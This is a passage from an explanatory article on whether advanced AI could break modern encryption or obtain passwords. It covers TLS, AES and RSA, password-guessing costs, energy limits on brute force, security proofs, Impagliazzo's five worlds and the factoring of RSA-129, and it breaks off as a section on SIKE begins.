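# Could advanced AI break cryptography or extract passwords from people?

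## How encryption and passwords protect information

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to verify who sent it. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* lists everyday uses including web pages with a small lock beside the address, messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, video meetings, company data and bitcoin. The protection depends on secrets such as keys, which are long random numbers that computers generate and store, and passwords, which people make up and remember.

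People disagree about whether an AI far more capable than any person could get past this protection. Some expect that it would find a fast way to compute the keys, or would talk the secrets out of the people who hold them. Others say that sound cryptography holds against any intelligence. The two groups often mean different things by "breaking" encryption, and the difference is hard to see without knowing roughly how encryption works.

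### A visit to a bank's website

When a customer enters her bank's address in a browser, the browser and the bank's computer (the server) share no secret yet, and a stranger may be recording or altering everything that passes between them. The browser and server follow a set of rules called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets the goal that the connection should stay private and unaltered even if an attacker completely controls the network.

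The browser and server must first agree on a secret while that attacker watches. Public-key encryption lets strangers do this by using a published key to lock messages and a private key to unlock them. The best-known example is RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. According to a guideline on cryptographic standards from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the two keys are mathematically related, but nobody can efficiently work out the private key from the public one. In the newest form of the bank visit, the browser makes a fresh pair of keys and sends the server the public one. The server uses it to lock a random secret that only the browser can unlock. An older method, still common, uses elliptic curves, which are mathematical curves whose points follow a kind of arithmetic. Each side sends the other a public value, then combines the one it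 receives with its own private value to get the same secret.

The browser still cannot verify whether it shares that secret with the bank or with an impostor. The server therefore sends a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the bank's public key. It also sends a digital signature, a value made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key. The server signs a hash of the messages exchanged so far. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. It is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but, on typical outputs, infeasible to reverse. If an attacker has changed a single character of the messages, the hashes differ, the signature check fails and the browser must drop the connection.

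Servers often use RSA for this signing. TLS 1.3 no longer allows them to use their permanent RSA key to deliver the secret itself. Someone who computed the bank's private RSA key could therefore impersonate the bank to new visitors, but could not use that key to decrypt TLS 1.3 sessions recorded earlier.

Both ends now derive working keys from their shared secret and switch to symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. They usually use AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts data in 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Public-key methods are much slower, as NIST notes, so systems use them to set up keys and encrypt most of the data with AES. The account balance and the password that the customer types to log in are both sent this way. A well-run bank stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. At login, it applies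 the same hash function to whatever the customer types and compares the result with the stored hash.

### What it costs to find a key

An attacker who has recorded the AES traffic can always try every possible key until one works, which is called brute force. Cryptanalysis is the search for faster ways to defeat a cryptographic design. Security is usually measured in bits, and a system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. NIST's glossary defines *security strength* in essentially the same way. Each additional bit doubles the work, so breaking a system with 128 bits of security takes about 65,000 times as many steps as breaking one with 112. NIST approves strengths from 112 to 256 bits for US government use and no longer accepts 80 for protecting new data.

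A good symmetric cipher has as many bits of security as its key has bits. Public-key systems have fewer, because an attacker can use the public key to try to work out the private one. An RSA public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the two primes can compute the private key. The best known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 operations against RSA-2048, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), so its 2,048-bit key provides 112 bits of security. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different mathematical problem and need much shorter keys for the same security.

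The figure of 112 bits is based on the best published attack, and nobody has proved that a faster one does not exist. The security of RSA rests on a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that a given mathematical problem has no fast solution. The security of AES likewise rests on the failure of decades of attempts to find a practical shortcut. A new method could reduce the bits of security even if the keys stayed the same. NIST cautions that its forecasts of how long algorithms will stay secure are only estimates, which advances in technology or cryptanalysis could invalidate.

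One such advance would be a large quantum computer, a machine that uses the physics of very small particles to speed up certain calculations. It would quickly solve the problems behind both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so its owner could compute private keys from public ones. Nobody has built one large enough, but *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that estimates of the size of machine needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen steeply over the past decade.

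Quantum computers would weaken AES far less. The known quantum attack on AES-128 still requires about 2^64 sequential runs of the cipher, and splitting the work among many machines speeds it up only a little.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* reports that the first three standards were finished in 2024 and that experts' guesses about when a dangerous quantum computer will arrive range from a few years to a few decades. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, ML-KEM helps two parties establish a shared key and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

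Post-quantum encryption is already in ordinary use. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that it protected over 35% of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic for other sites. The drawback is that it sends more data. Setting up a key with ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of messages, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve.

### Why a password is not a key

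A computer picks an encryption key at random, and nobody has to remember it. People have to remember and type passwords, so passwords are short. This makes them much easier to guess, even when a computer chooses them at random.

A standard keyboard can type 95 printable symbols, so a password of eight randomly chosen symbols has 95^8 possible combinations, about 6.6 × 10^15, or 53 bits. An attacker with a rack of graphics cards might test 10^11 guesses a second against a fast hash function, which is a fast but realistic rate. The table shows how long trying every combination would take at that rate. On average, the attacker would find the password in half that time.

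| Secret | Possibilities | Bits | Time at 10^11 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random password, 8 characters | 6.6 × 10^15 | 53 | about 18 hours |
| Key of DES, the US standard of 1977 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 56 | about 8 days |
| Random password, 12 characters | 5.4 × 10^23 | 79 | about 170,000 years |
| AES key, 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | about 10^20 years |

The last figure is nearly eight billion times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need 10^14 years, even ignoring the energy the search would consume. A random password would need 20 characters to match a 128-bit key. NIST withdrew DES, a much weaker cipher, in 2005 because computers had become fast enough to break it.

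All this assumes that the attacker can guess freely, which isn't true at the bank's login page because the server can lock the account after a few wrong attempts. The danger comes when someone steals the file of hashes and tests guesses on their own computers. Deliberately slow hash functions reduce that danger. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cites a rate of about 60 guesses a second on a high-end graphics card for one such function, Argon2id, with demanding settings. At that speed, a single card would need about 3.5 million years to try all the random eight-character passwords.

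Most people, however, use words, names, dates and familiar patterns instead of random passwords, and attackers try those first. The same paper uses a list of five billion likely passwords. With Argon2id, searching that list would take about 2.7 years on one card, while an attacker making 10^11 guesses a second would finish in a twentieth of a second.

*Watch and Crack* (2026), a study of passwords filmed through smart glasses, had 16 participants type passwords that people had chosen and passwords that a password manager had generated. It estimated that knowledge of human habits gives an attacker an advantage of 10 to 20 bits at equal length, which reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of about a thousand to a million. Human-chosen passwords of ten characters or more would still have taken centuries to crack without the video at 10^10 guesses a second, but with it even some 16-character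 ones were cracked within hours or days.

*Optimizing Password Cracking for Digital Investigations* (2025) took a cruder approach and submitted the hashes of people's passwords to two free online cracking tools. The tools recovered 32.6% of eight-character passwords made of upper- and lower-case letters, 16.0% of those that also had digits and 3.9% of those that had special characters as well. A determined attacker could recover more by computing new guesses. Dictionaries of common words were enough to recover between half and three quarters of passwords made by joining three words, a method some national guidance recommends.

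The gap is wide enough that Rescorla warns designers against using a password as the shared secret for a TLS connection, because someone who observes the opening messages could then guess it by brute force. The bank's customer also knows her password, so someone could trick her into reading it out over the telephone. No one can do that with the AES key that protects her visit, because she never sees it.

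### What "breaking encryption" can mean

NIST calls a cipher broken if an attacker can find the key, or recover the message without it, "with an acceptable amount of work". News reports and casual arguments use the word far more loosely. At least five different outcomes go by the same name:

1. A theoretical speed-up. Someone finds a method that takes fewer steps than earlier ones but remains far out of reach. Often this is an asymptotic result, a statement about how an attack's cost grows as keys get larger, which need not say anything about keys in use. The quantum attack on lattices that the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 is an extreme case, since by the account in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) it would need a computer of at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the universe has atoms to build.

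2. A break of a weakened version. AES-128 repeats its scrambling step ten times. Researchers study reduced-round ciphers, versions with fewer repetitions, to learn how much safety margin the full design has. An attack on seven rounds does not open anyone's bank session.

3. A break of a deployed algorithm, at the key sizes in use and on machines that exist. DES ended this way through brute force. The hash function SHA-1 lost its place in new digital signatures after cryptanalysts showed that it was weaker than its designers had thought. A practical attack on RSA-2048 would belong here too, and the cryptographer Chris Peikert told Metz that it would be "very, very serious".

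4. A flaw in software. The algorithm is sound, but the program that runs it picks predictable keys, skips a check or leaks information through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes. NIST counts the search for such errors as cryptanalysis as well, though the remedy is different: the maker corrects the program and keeps the algorithm.

5. Theft of the key or password. The attacker copies it from a hacked computer, or obtains it by social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people; phishing, with its false messages and imitation login pages, is the commonest form. No mathematics has failed. As NIST observes, anyone who has the key can easily decrypt the data.

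The last three differ greatly in how many people they expose, though they may look identical to a customer whose account is empty. A stolen password exposes one account, a software flaw exposes the users of one program, and a practical break of RSA would put at risk every system that still relied on it. The first two expose nobody immediately, but they may be a reason to worry about later years.

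The dispute about advanced AI concerns two ways an attacker could obtain a secret. The first is to calculate it from information that is public or already captured, such as public keys, recorded traffic or stolen hashes. People disagree about whether fast methods exist for problems that have resisted decades of human effort, and whether greater intelligence would find them. (An AI might also find software flaws by analysis, but that wouldn't settle the mathematical question.) The second is to leave the encryption alone and get someone to reveal the secret or use it on the attacker's behalf. The risk then depends on how far persuasion can go and how much one deceived person can give away.

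## The argument that strong encryption would withstand any intelligence

The claim that strong encryption would withstand any intelligence concerns attempts to calculate secrets from recorded traffic and public keys. It assumes that the algorithms run at full strength, the software has no flaws and nobody reveals a secret. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an essay by a consultant who prepares companies for quantum computers, gives the popular version of the argument, which is that an AI is a program running on ordinary chips and so faces the same limits as every other program.

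Some limits on breaking encryption are much firmer than others. Mathematicians can prove that intelligence doesn't help break one unusual cipher, the one-time pad. The case for the ciphers in everyday use depends on how much computation it takes to search for a key, and on the belief that nobody will find a much faster method.

### A cipher that no intelligence can break

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon found that a cipher can keep a message completely safe even from an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. The one-time pad does this by combining the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

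Suppose a diplomat wants to tell a colleague to meet in Vienna, and the two already share a random key, QHCXMB. The diplomat numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, subtracting 26 from any total above 25. The V of VIENNA (21) plus Q (16) makes 37, which becomes 11, or L. VIENNA becomes LPGKZB, and the colleague subtracts the key to recover the message.

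Someone who intercepts LPGKZB can subtract keys too:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| QHCXMB | VIENNA |
| IVFZRO | DUBLIN |
| LWZGMJ | ATHENS |

All 26^6 keys, about 309 million, are equally likely. Trying them all produces every possible string of six letters exactly once, so the ciphertext (the encrypted text) is no evidence for one city over another. An attacker who thought there was a 60% chance that the message was Vienna before seeing the ciphertext would still think so afterwards. Shannon called this perfect secrecy, which means that P(message | ciphertext) = P(message) for every message and every ciphertext. A superhuman intelligence might guess Vienna from a hotel booking, but it could learn only from the ciphertext that the message has six letters.

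Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, some messages could not have produced the intercepted ciphertext under any key, so the attacker could rule them out. A one-gigabyte video therefore needs a one-gigabyte key, which the sender must deliver secretly beforehand. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, explains that every message needs a new key because anyone who learns one message can subtract it from its ciphertext and recover the key.

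Armies and diplomats have used the pad despite this burden, but a bank's website and a new visitor cannot, because they have had no chance to exchange a key in private. Security technologist Bruce Schneier says in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018) that the pad replaces the easy problem of designing a good cipher with the much harder one of managing and guarding the keys.

Everyday ciphers give up perfect secrecy so that a short key can protect a lot of data. Shannon estimated how much ciphertext an attacker needs before only one key gives a sensible message. His estimate was about 30 letters for a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, and his formula gives roughly 55 letters of English for a 128-bit key. A visit to a bank's website produces far more text than that, so the recorded traffic contains enough information for an attacker with unlimited computing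 power to find the AES key. The amount of work involved protects the customer. Stinson calls this computational security, meaning that even the best method of breaking the system takes some very large number of operations.

### The energy needed to try every key

Physics sets a minimum energy for some of that work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. A colder computer can therefore use less energy. But space is at about 3 kelvin, and *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) points out, in a passage from Schneier's 1996 textbook, that cooling a computer below that takes extra energy. At 3 kelvin the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

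If testing a key costs no more than erasing a single bit, trying every key takes at least this much energy:

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^16 joules | 2.7 terawatt-hours, or nearly four months' output from a one-gigawatt power station |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | about 3 × 10^54 joules | the Sun's entire output for more than 10^20 years |

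The Sun has about five billion years left. Schneier calculates that even a supernova would release only enough energy to count to about 2^219, and a 256-bit key has more than 100 billion times that many possible values.

The 128-bit figure is much less reassuring, since many countries could spare that much energy. AES-128 is safe from brute force because real computers use far more energy than the minimum. Testing a key takes thousands of operations on bits, each using an amount of energy far above Landauer's limit. If a rack of graphics cards tests 10^11 keys a second and draws 5 kilowatts, trying all 2^128 keys takes about 1.7 × 10^31 joules, or 12 hours of the Sun's entire output. The hardware would have to become more than 10^15 times as efficient to reach the figure in the table.

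Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. Goldberg (2001) objected to Schneier's argument for this reason in *septillion operations per second*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit. Such computers remain experimental, and they would still have to carry out every step of the search. At 10^30 keys a second, trying every 256-bit key would take more than 10^39 years.

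A large quantum computer would need fewer steps than an ordinary computer to find a key. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, takes about 2^(n/2) runs of the cipher for an n-bit key, or 2^64 for AES-128. At a billion runs a second, a machine would need about 500 years for AES-128 and 10^22 years for AES-256. Schneier regards Grover's algorithm as "basically an upper limit" on what quantum computers can gain against symmetric ciphers. Mathematicians have proved that limit for searches that only try keys and check the cipher's output, but not for methods that exploit how the cipher works inside.

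### Why symmetric ciphers are hard to untangle

Cipher designers try to leave no structure that an attacker could exploit. A typical round of AES replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and adds a value derived from the key. The table makes the relation between input and output nonlinear, so an attacker cannot break the cipher by solving linear equations. The mixing spreads every change, so after a few rounds, altering one bit of the input alters about half the bits of the output, with no obvious pattern.

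While discussing an AI-produced attack on reduced-round AES, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compared cipher design to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Designers choose steps that are quick to apply but messy to undo, and he doubts that many more hours of machine intelligence would be enough to undo them. He allows that AI might eventually make progress with entirely new techniques, and he hopes it could also help people design stronger ciphers.

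Schneier makes a similar point about aliens. He wrote in 2018 that public-key cryptography is all number theory, and so is potentially vulnerable to "more mathematically inclined aliens". Symmetric cryptography is "so much nonlinear muddle", and it is so easy to add more muddle and longer keys that he finds a complete break unimaginable. He suggests a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds, which he expects to stay secure unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what people now understand. This version has about nine times as many rounds as AES-256, which is a modest amount of extra computation for the defender.

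None of this proves that strong encryption would withstand any intelligence. *Cryptanalytic methods*, a set of lecture notes, describes the construction of symmetric ciphers as a "Black Art" guided by rules of thumb. One messy design, the once widely used symmetric cipher RC4, was broken because its output had statistical biases. Schneier himself warns that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break, which is why cryptographers trust only designs that other experts have attacked for years. AES has survived such attacks since before it became a standard in 2001. This is good evidence that it can withstand attackers of roughly human ability, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a far greater intelligence.

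### What a security proof establishes

Security proofs for everyday encryption are usually conditional. A typical proof, called a reduction, shows how to turn any successful attack on a system into a solution to a problem that experts believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attack exists.

The proof needs an exact definition of a successful attack, and the usual one is a game. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (Calderon, Johansson and Günlü, 2026) describes it for public-key encryption. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee picks one by coin toss, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker must say which message it contains. A blind guess is right half the time. The encryption is secure in this sense if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time can do noticeably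 better.

One common way of using AES, called counter mode, imitates the one-time pad. The computer encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the secret key and uses the output as the pad. Suppose that some attacker can win a game against this system with probability 1/2 + ε. Anyone could then use that attacker to test whether a string of bits came from AES or is truly random:

1. Let the attacker choose two messages.
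2. Toss a coin to pick one, combine it with the string and give the attacker the result.
3. If the attacker names the right message, answer "AES". Otherwise answer "random".

When the string is random, the attacker faces a real one-time pad and guesses correctly exactly half the time. When the string comes from AES, the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. The test can therefore tell the two apart with the same advantage, ε, that the attacker had in the game. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker thinks, so it applies equally to a person and a superhuman AI.

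The proof does not show that AES output is hard to tell from randomness, which remains an assumption. Nobody has even proved that one-way functions exist. Proving that they do would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts believe the answer is no.

*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* claims that cracking RSA or AES would take a breakthrough comparable to proving that P equals NP. This overstates what is required, because factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo sorted this and other possibilities into five hypothetical worlds. A fast attack on AES at its fixed key sizes would not settle whether P equals NP either. The essay also treats reading an RSA message as equivalent to factoring the public key, but nobody has proved that every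 way of reading the message would reveal the factors.

Some assumptions have more support than others. ML-KEM relies on a variant of Learning With Errors, the problem of solving a set of linear equations after someone has added small random errors. The computer scientist Oded Regev proved in 2005 that a fast method for random cases of Learning With Errors would give a fast quantum method for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. The proof is reassuring because an encryption system generates its keys at random, and for many problems random cases are much easier than the hardest ones. However, even the hardest cases may have a fast solution that nobody has found.

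A proof also covers only the attacks that its game allows. In the games above, the attacker cannot steal the key, measure how long the calculation takes or exploit software that uses the same counter values twice.

### Whether AI can learn from wrong keys

Samid (2026), of Case Western Reserve University, claims in *AI Brute Force Cryptanalysis* that AI can make brute force much faster. Decrypting with a wrong key gives a wrong message, and Samid argues that these failures, which people used to throw away, contain information about the right key. An AI could study them, rank the remaining keys by probability and try the most likely first. Each new failure would improve the ranking, so that the search would take "seconds instead of years". The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

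Ranking guesses by likelihood works well for passwords because people choose them in predictable ways, but an AES key is random, so any clues would have to come from failed guesses.

A sound cipher provides no such clues. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right gives output that looks as random as the output from a completely wrong key, so an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. In an ideal cipher, each key scrambles the data independently of all the others, so someone who has tried 2^66 keys (about 7 × 10^19) without success has learned only that those keys are wrong. Each remaining key's chance of being right has risen by the same tiny proportion, about one part in 4.6 × 10^18, so the attacker has no reason to try one before another.

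AES is not an ideal cipher, so Samid could be right if its outputs under different keys are related in a way nobody has noticed. Finding such a relationship would be a major discovery, and demonstrating it would take little computation. A researcher could reveal 108 bits of an AES key, leaving about a million candidates, and check whether an AI that had seen half the wrong decryptions ranked the right key better than chance. Samid reports no experiment. He concedes that "nothing spectacular has been shown yet", and as a remedy he recommends a family of ciphers he helped develop.

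Calderon and colleagues tested whether neural networks can find patterns in ciphertext. They trained four networks to distinguish encryptions of a fixed message, all zeros, from encryptions of random messages, in most cases using 500,000 examples of each. No network did significantly better than guessing against the encryption inside ML-KEM or HQC, another post-quantum scheme, or against combinations of sound symmetric ciphers. Networks did beat chance on RC4, on RSA without its usual random padding and on AES when the software kept resetting its counter, so the method could find a pattern when there was one. The researchers caution that failing to find a pattern does not prove security. Their networks also saw only ciphertexts, whereas the standard definition of security for public-key encryption assumes the attacker has the public key as well.

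Neural networks have had more success with ciphers weakened by using fewer rounds of scrambling, which leaves some patterns for a network to learn. According to *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025), they can pick up non-random features in ciphertext that classical methods miss. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports successes against 11 rounds of the cipher Speck and 13 rounds of its relative Simon, when the attacker has the advantage of seeing data encrypted with several related keys. The networks' success has not carried over to the full versions of Speck and Simon, which have at least 22 and 32 rounds.

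### The possibility of a shortcut

The energy calculation rules out trying every 256-bit key, but a clever attacker would look for a shortcut. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. Testing them all at 10^11 a second would take more than 120 million years, yet people break such ciphers by hand after noticing which letters appear most often.

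Shortcuts have reduced the work of attacking RSA far more. Factoring an RSA-2048 key by testing every prime number of the right size would mean trying more than 2^1000 candidates, which no physically possible computer could do. The best known method takes about 2^112 operations. If each operation erases one bit at about 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, Landauer's minimum energy for the whole attack is only about 40 megawatt-hours, roughly the electricity four American homes use in a year. Real computers would need vastly more, but the drop from 2^1000 to 2^112 came entirely from better mathematics.

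Critics of the argument therefore accept the energy calculation but question how much security it implies. The total is the energy per step multiplied by the number of steps, and the laws of physics don't determine how many steps the best possible method would take. Even *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* calls the strength of public-key schemes a conjecture that a mathematical breakthrough could overturn, though it adds that AI has so far produced no new algorithms for these problems. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, likewise wrote in June that "AI isn't advancing cryptography", while crediting it with superhuman skill at finding software flaws. Both describe AI before the cryptanalysis results of July 2026, and neither gives a reason why a much better mathematician could not find a shortcut.

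## The argument that a superhuman mathematician could break encryption

Some people argue that a far better mathematician could break encryption, meaning find a way to compute private keys of the sizes people use, on computers that exist. They reason that nobody has proved that any public-key system in use is hard to break, and few people have ever tried to break any given one, so someone far more able might find a method that they missed.

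Cryptographers accept that they have no proof that public-key encryption is secure. Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his August 1977 magazine column, *A new kind of cipher*. He reported that its inventors could not rule out a fast method for factoring large numbers, or some other attack they had not thought of, though they considered both possibilities "extremely remote". In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) wrote that there was still no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard. People trusted RSA because two decades of intense research had produced no good method of attack, but factoring methods had improved greatly over the same period. He called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

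### Impagliazzo's five worlds

A problem can be hard without being useful for encryption, as Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) points out. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in what kinds of hard problem they contain, and nobody knows which one we live in.

He illustrates them with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to show the class the answer afterwards, so he needs a problem whose solution is quick to check. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Someone who uses encryption similarly needs a problem that she can solve and an eavesdropper can't.

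In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something equivalent for practical purposes is true, so Gauss can solve any problem whose solution Grouse can check. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that one-way functions can't exist in this world. Reversing a function means searching for an input that gives the known output, and because checking a candidate is quick, the search is quick too. An attacker can therefore compute any private key from the public one. The one-time pad would still be secure because it doesn't rely on a hard problem.

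In Heuristica, some problems have hard cases, but these are so rare that finding one is itself difficult. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would keep Gauss busy for more than a day. Encryption works no better than in Algorithmica. A bank and its customer would have to spend about as long setting up a secret as an eavesdropper would spend uncovering it, and a determined eavesdropper will spend far more time than people can spare for every login.

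Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Hard problems are common there, but one-way functions don't exist. The blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that people in Pessiland can easily create hard problems, but not ones they know the solution to. Grouse can give Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve it either. Such problems are useless for encryption, because the intended recipient must be able to read the message.

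Minicrypt has one-way functions, so Grouse finally wins. He picks a number x, computes y = f(x) and asks Gauss for an input that gives y. One-way functions are enough for symmetric encryption, hash functions and digital signatures. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions alone. But public-key encryption is impossible, so strangers cannot agree on a secret while someone listens. The bank's customer could have an encrypted connection only if she and the bank had already exchanged a key in private.

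In Cryptomania, public-key encryption also works. Grouse and a favourite pupil could talk in front of the whole class and agree on a problem whose answer they both knew but Gauss did not. Impagliazzo thought this world was closest to reality because, as far as anyone knew, RSA was secure.

He made two simplifications that affect how the worlds apply to real encryption. He set aside exact running times, including whether a method that takes n^100 steps would be fast enough to use. He also assumed that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm there. Real people don't, so they could be living in Minicrypt and still use public-key encryption every day because nobody has found the algorithms that break it, which a superhuman mathematician might find.

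### Why proving that P differs from NP would not be enough

Most experts expect that P and NP differ, but a proof of this would at most rule out Algorithmica. Heuristica and Pessiland would still be possible, and neither has any encryption that relies on hard problems.

Whether P equals NP is a question about the worst case. If P differs from NP, then for some problems every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be very rare. Encryption needs problems that are hard on average, because almost every randomly chosen key must be hard to find.

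Doge Protocol (2023) asked on a NIST-hosted mailing list, in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, whether AI could learn to break encryption. In a reply two years later, the cryptographer Daniel Apon used the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a list of places, to illustrate the difference between solving every case of a problem and solving the cases that arise in practice. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Yet planning a tour of London's pubs is fairly easy, because nobody arranged the pubs to make it difficult.

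Early designers of public-key systems ran into the same difficulty. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, speculated that it could rely on an NP-complete problem. Other researchers then devised a system with a guarantee that anyone who could efficiently break it for every key could also efficiently solve an NP-complete problem. But this guarantee does not rule out an attacker who can break 999 of every thousand keys and so read nearly everyone's messages.

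Even a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that RSA is secure, because experts doubt that factoring is NP-complete. Lattice systems have stronger theoretical support from Regev's proof about Learning With Errors, but nobody has shown that the lattice problems in that proof are NP-complete, so they too could be easy even if P and NP differ.

### Why public-key encryption is more exposed than symmetric encryption

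*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (September 2026), argues that AI might break public-key encryption but that symmetric encryption will probably survive. A symmetric cipher needs only a one-way function, and almost any function that scrambles its input thoroughly seems much harder to run backwards than forwards. There are so many ways to scramble data that it would be very surprising if all of them could be undone.

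Public-key encryption needs something rarer, a mathematical relationship between the published key and the private one, which an attacker can also study. Schneier's remark about aliens is based on this contrast.

Mathematicians have found few suitable relationships. In 1995 Impagliazzo wrote that every public-key system known to be secure relied on factoring or on discrete logarithms, a related problem in number theory. He warned that fast methods for those two problems would leave no candidate to replace the broken systems. He did not count systems that use error-correcting codes, which are almost as old as RSA but less efficient. Researchers have since developed lattice systems as well, so one discovery is now less likely to defeat every known system. (McEliece, the oldest system that uses such codes, has survived for nearly fifty years, although an AI-assisted attack in August 2026 lowered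 estimates of its strength.)

Nobody knows how to make public-key encryption from an arbitrary one-way function. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that the usual methods of proof cannot do it. AI Frontiers goes further, speculating from the number of failed post-quantum schemes that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper work it out.

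### RSA-129 and the estimate of 40 quadrillion years

RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first reader of Gardner's column who could decode a message encrypted with a 129-digit public key, now known as RSA-129. The column estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number, of 125 or 126 digits, would take 40 quadrillion years, though people often quote that figure as the prediction for RSA-129. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994, less than 17 years after the column appeared.

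Atkins and colleagues also checked the estimate of 40 quadrillion years, which came from Ron Rivest, the R in RSA. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in one nanosecond. At that rate, 40 quadrillion years is enough for 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. But the best published method at the time, Pollard's rho method, needs only about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most 1.3 × 10^32, a tenth as many. Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted the zeros.

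The tenfold error hardly matters beside what happened next. Rivest's machine was imaginary, and in 1994 still barely conceivable, but it allows a comparison of methods on the same hardware:

| Method | Number to factor | Time on Rivest's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate, 1977 | 125 digits | 40 quadrillion years |
| Pollard's rho method, counted correctly | 125 digits | 4 quadrillion years |
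| Elliptic curve method, 1994 | 129 digits | about 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve, 1994 | 129 digits | probably less than a day |

Better mathematics accounts for all of the improvement after the corrected estimate. The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, which avoids testing possible factors one at a time. It looks instead for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. A small example is 1,649:

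1. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a perfect square, but their product is 6,400, or 80².
2. Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
3. This means that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194.
4. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

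For RSA-129, about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines did most of the searching, which took less than 220 days. A large parallel computer then spent 45 hours combining the results to factor the number. By 2015, factoring the same number took about a day and $30 of rented computing.

Mathematics has continued to matter more than hardware. Researchers factored a 240-digit number in 2019, and *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) relays the journalist Dan Goodin's observation that better algorithms contributed more to the speed than faster computers did.

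RSA remained usable because the work of factoring still grows very quickly with the length of the key. RSA-129 is only 426 bits long, and users moved to longer keys. The case is good evidence that predictions of how much work an attack will take can be wildly wrong, but it does not show that factoring is easy.

### SIKE and the theorem from 1997

SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, failed completely. It used a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it under consideration as a possible standard, and by the end of that month two researchers had broken it.

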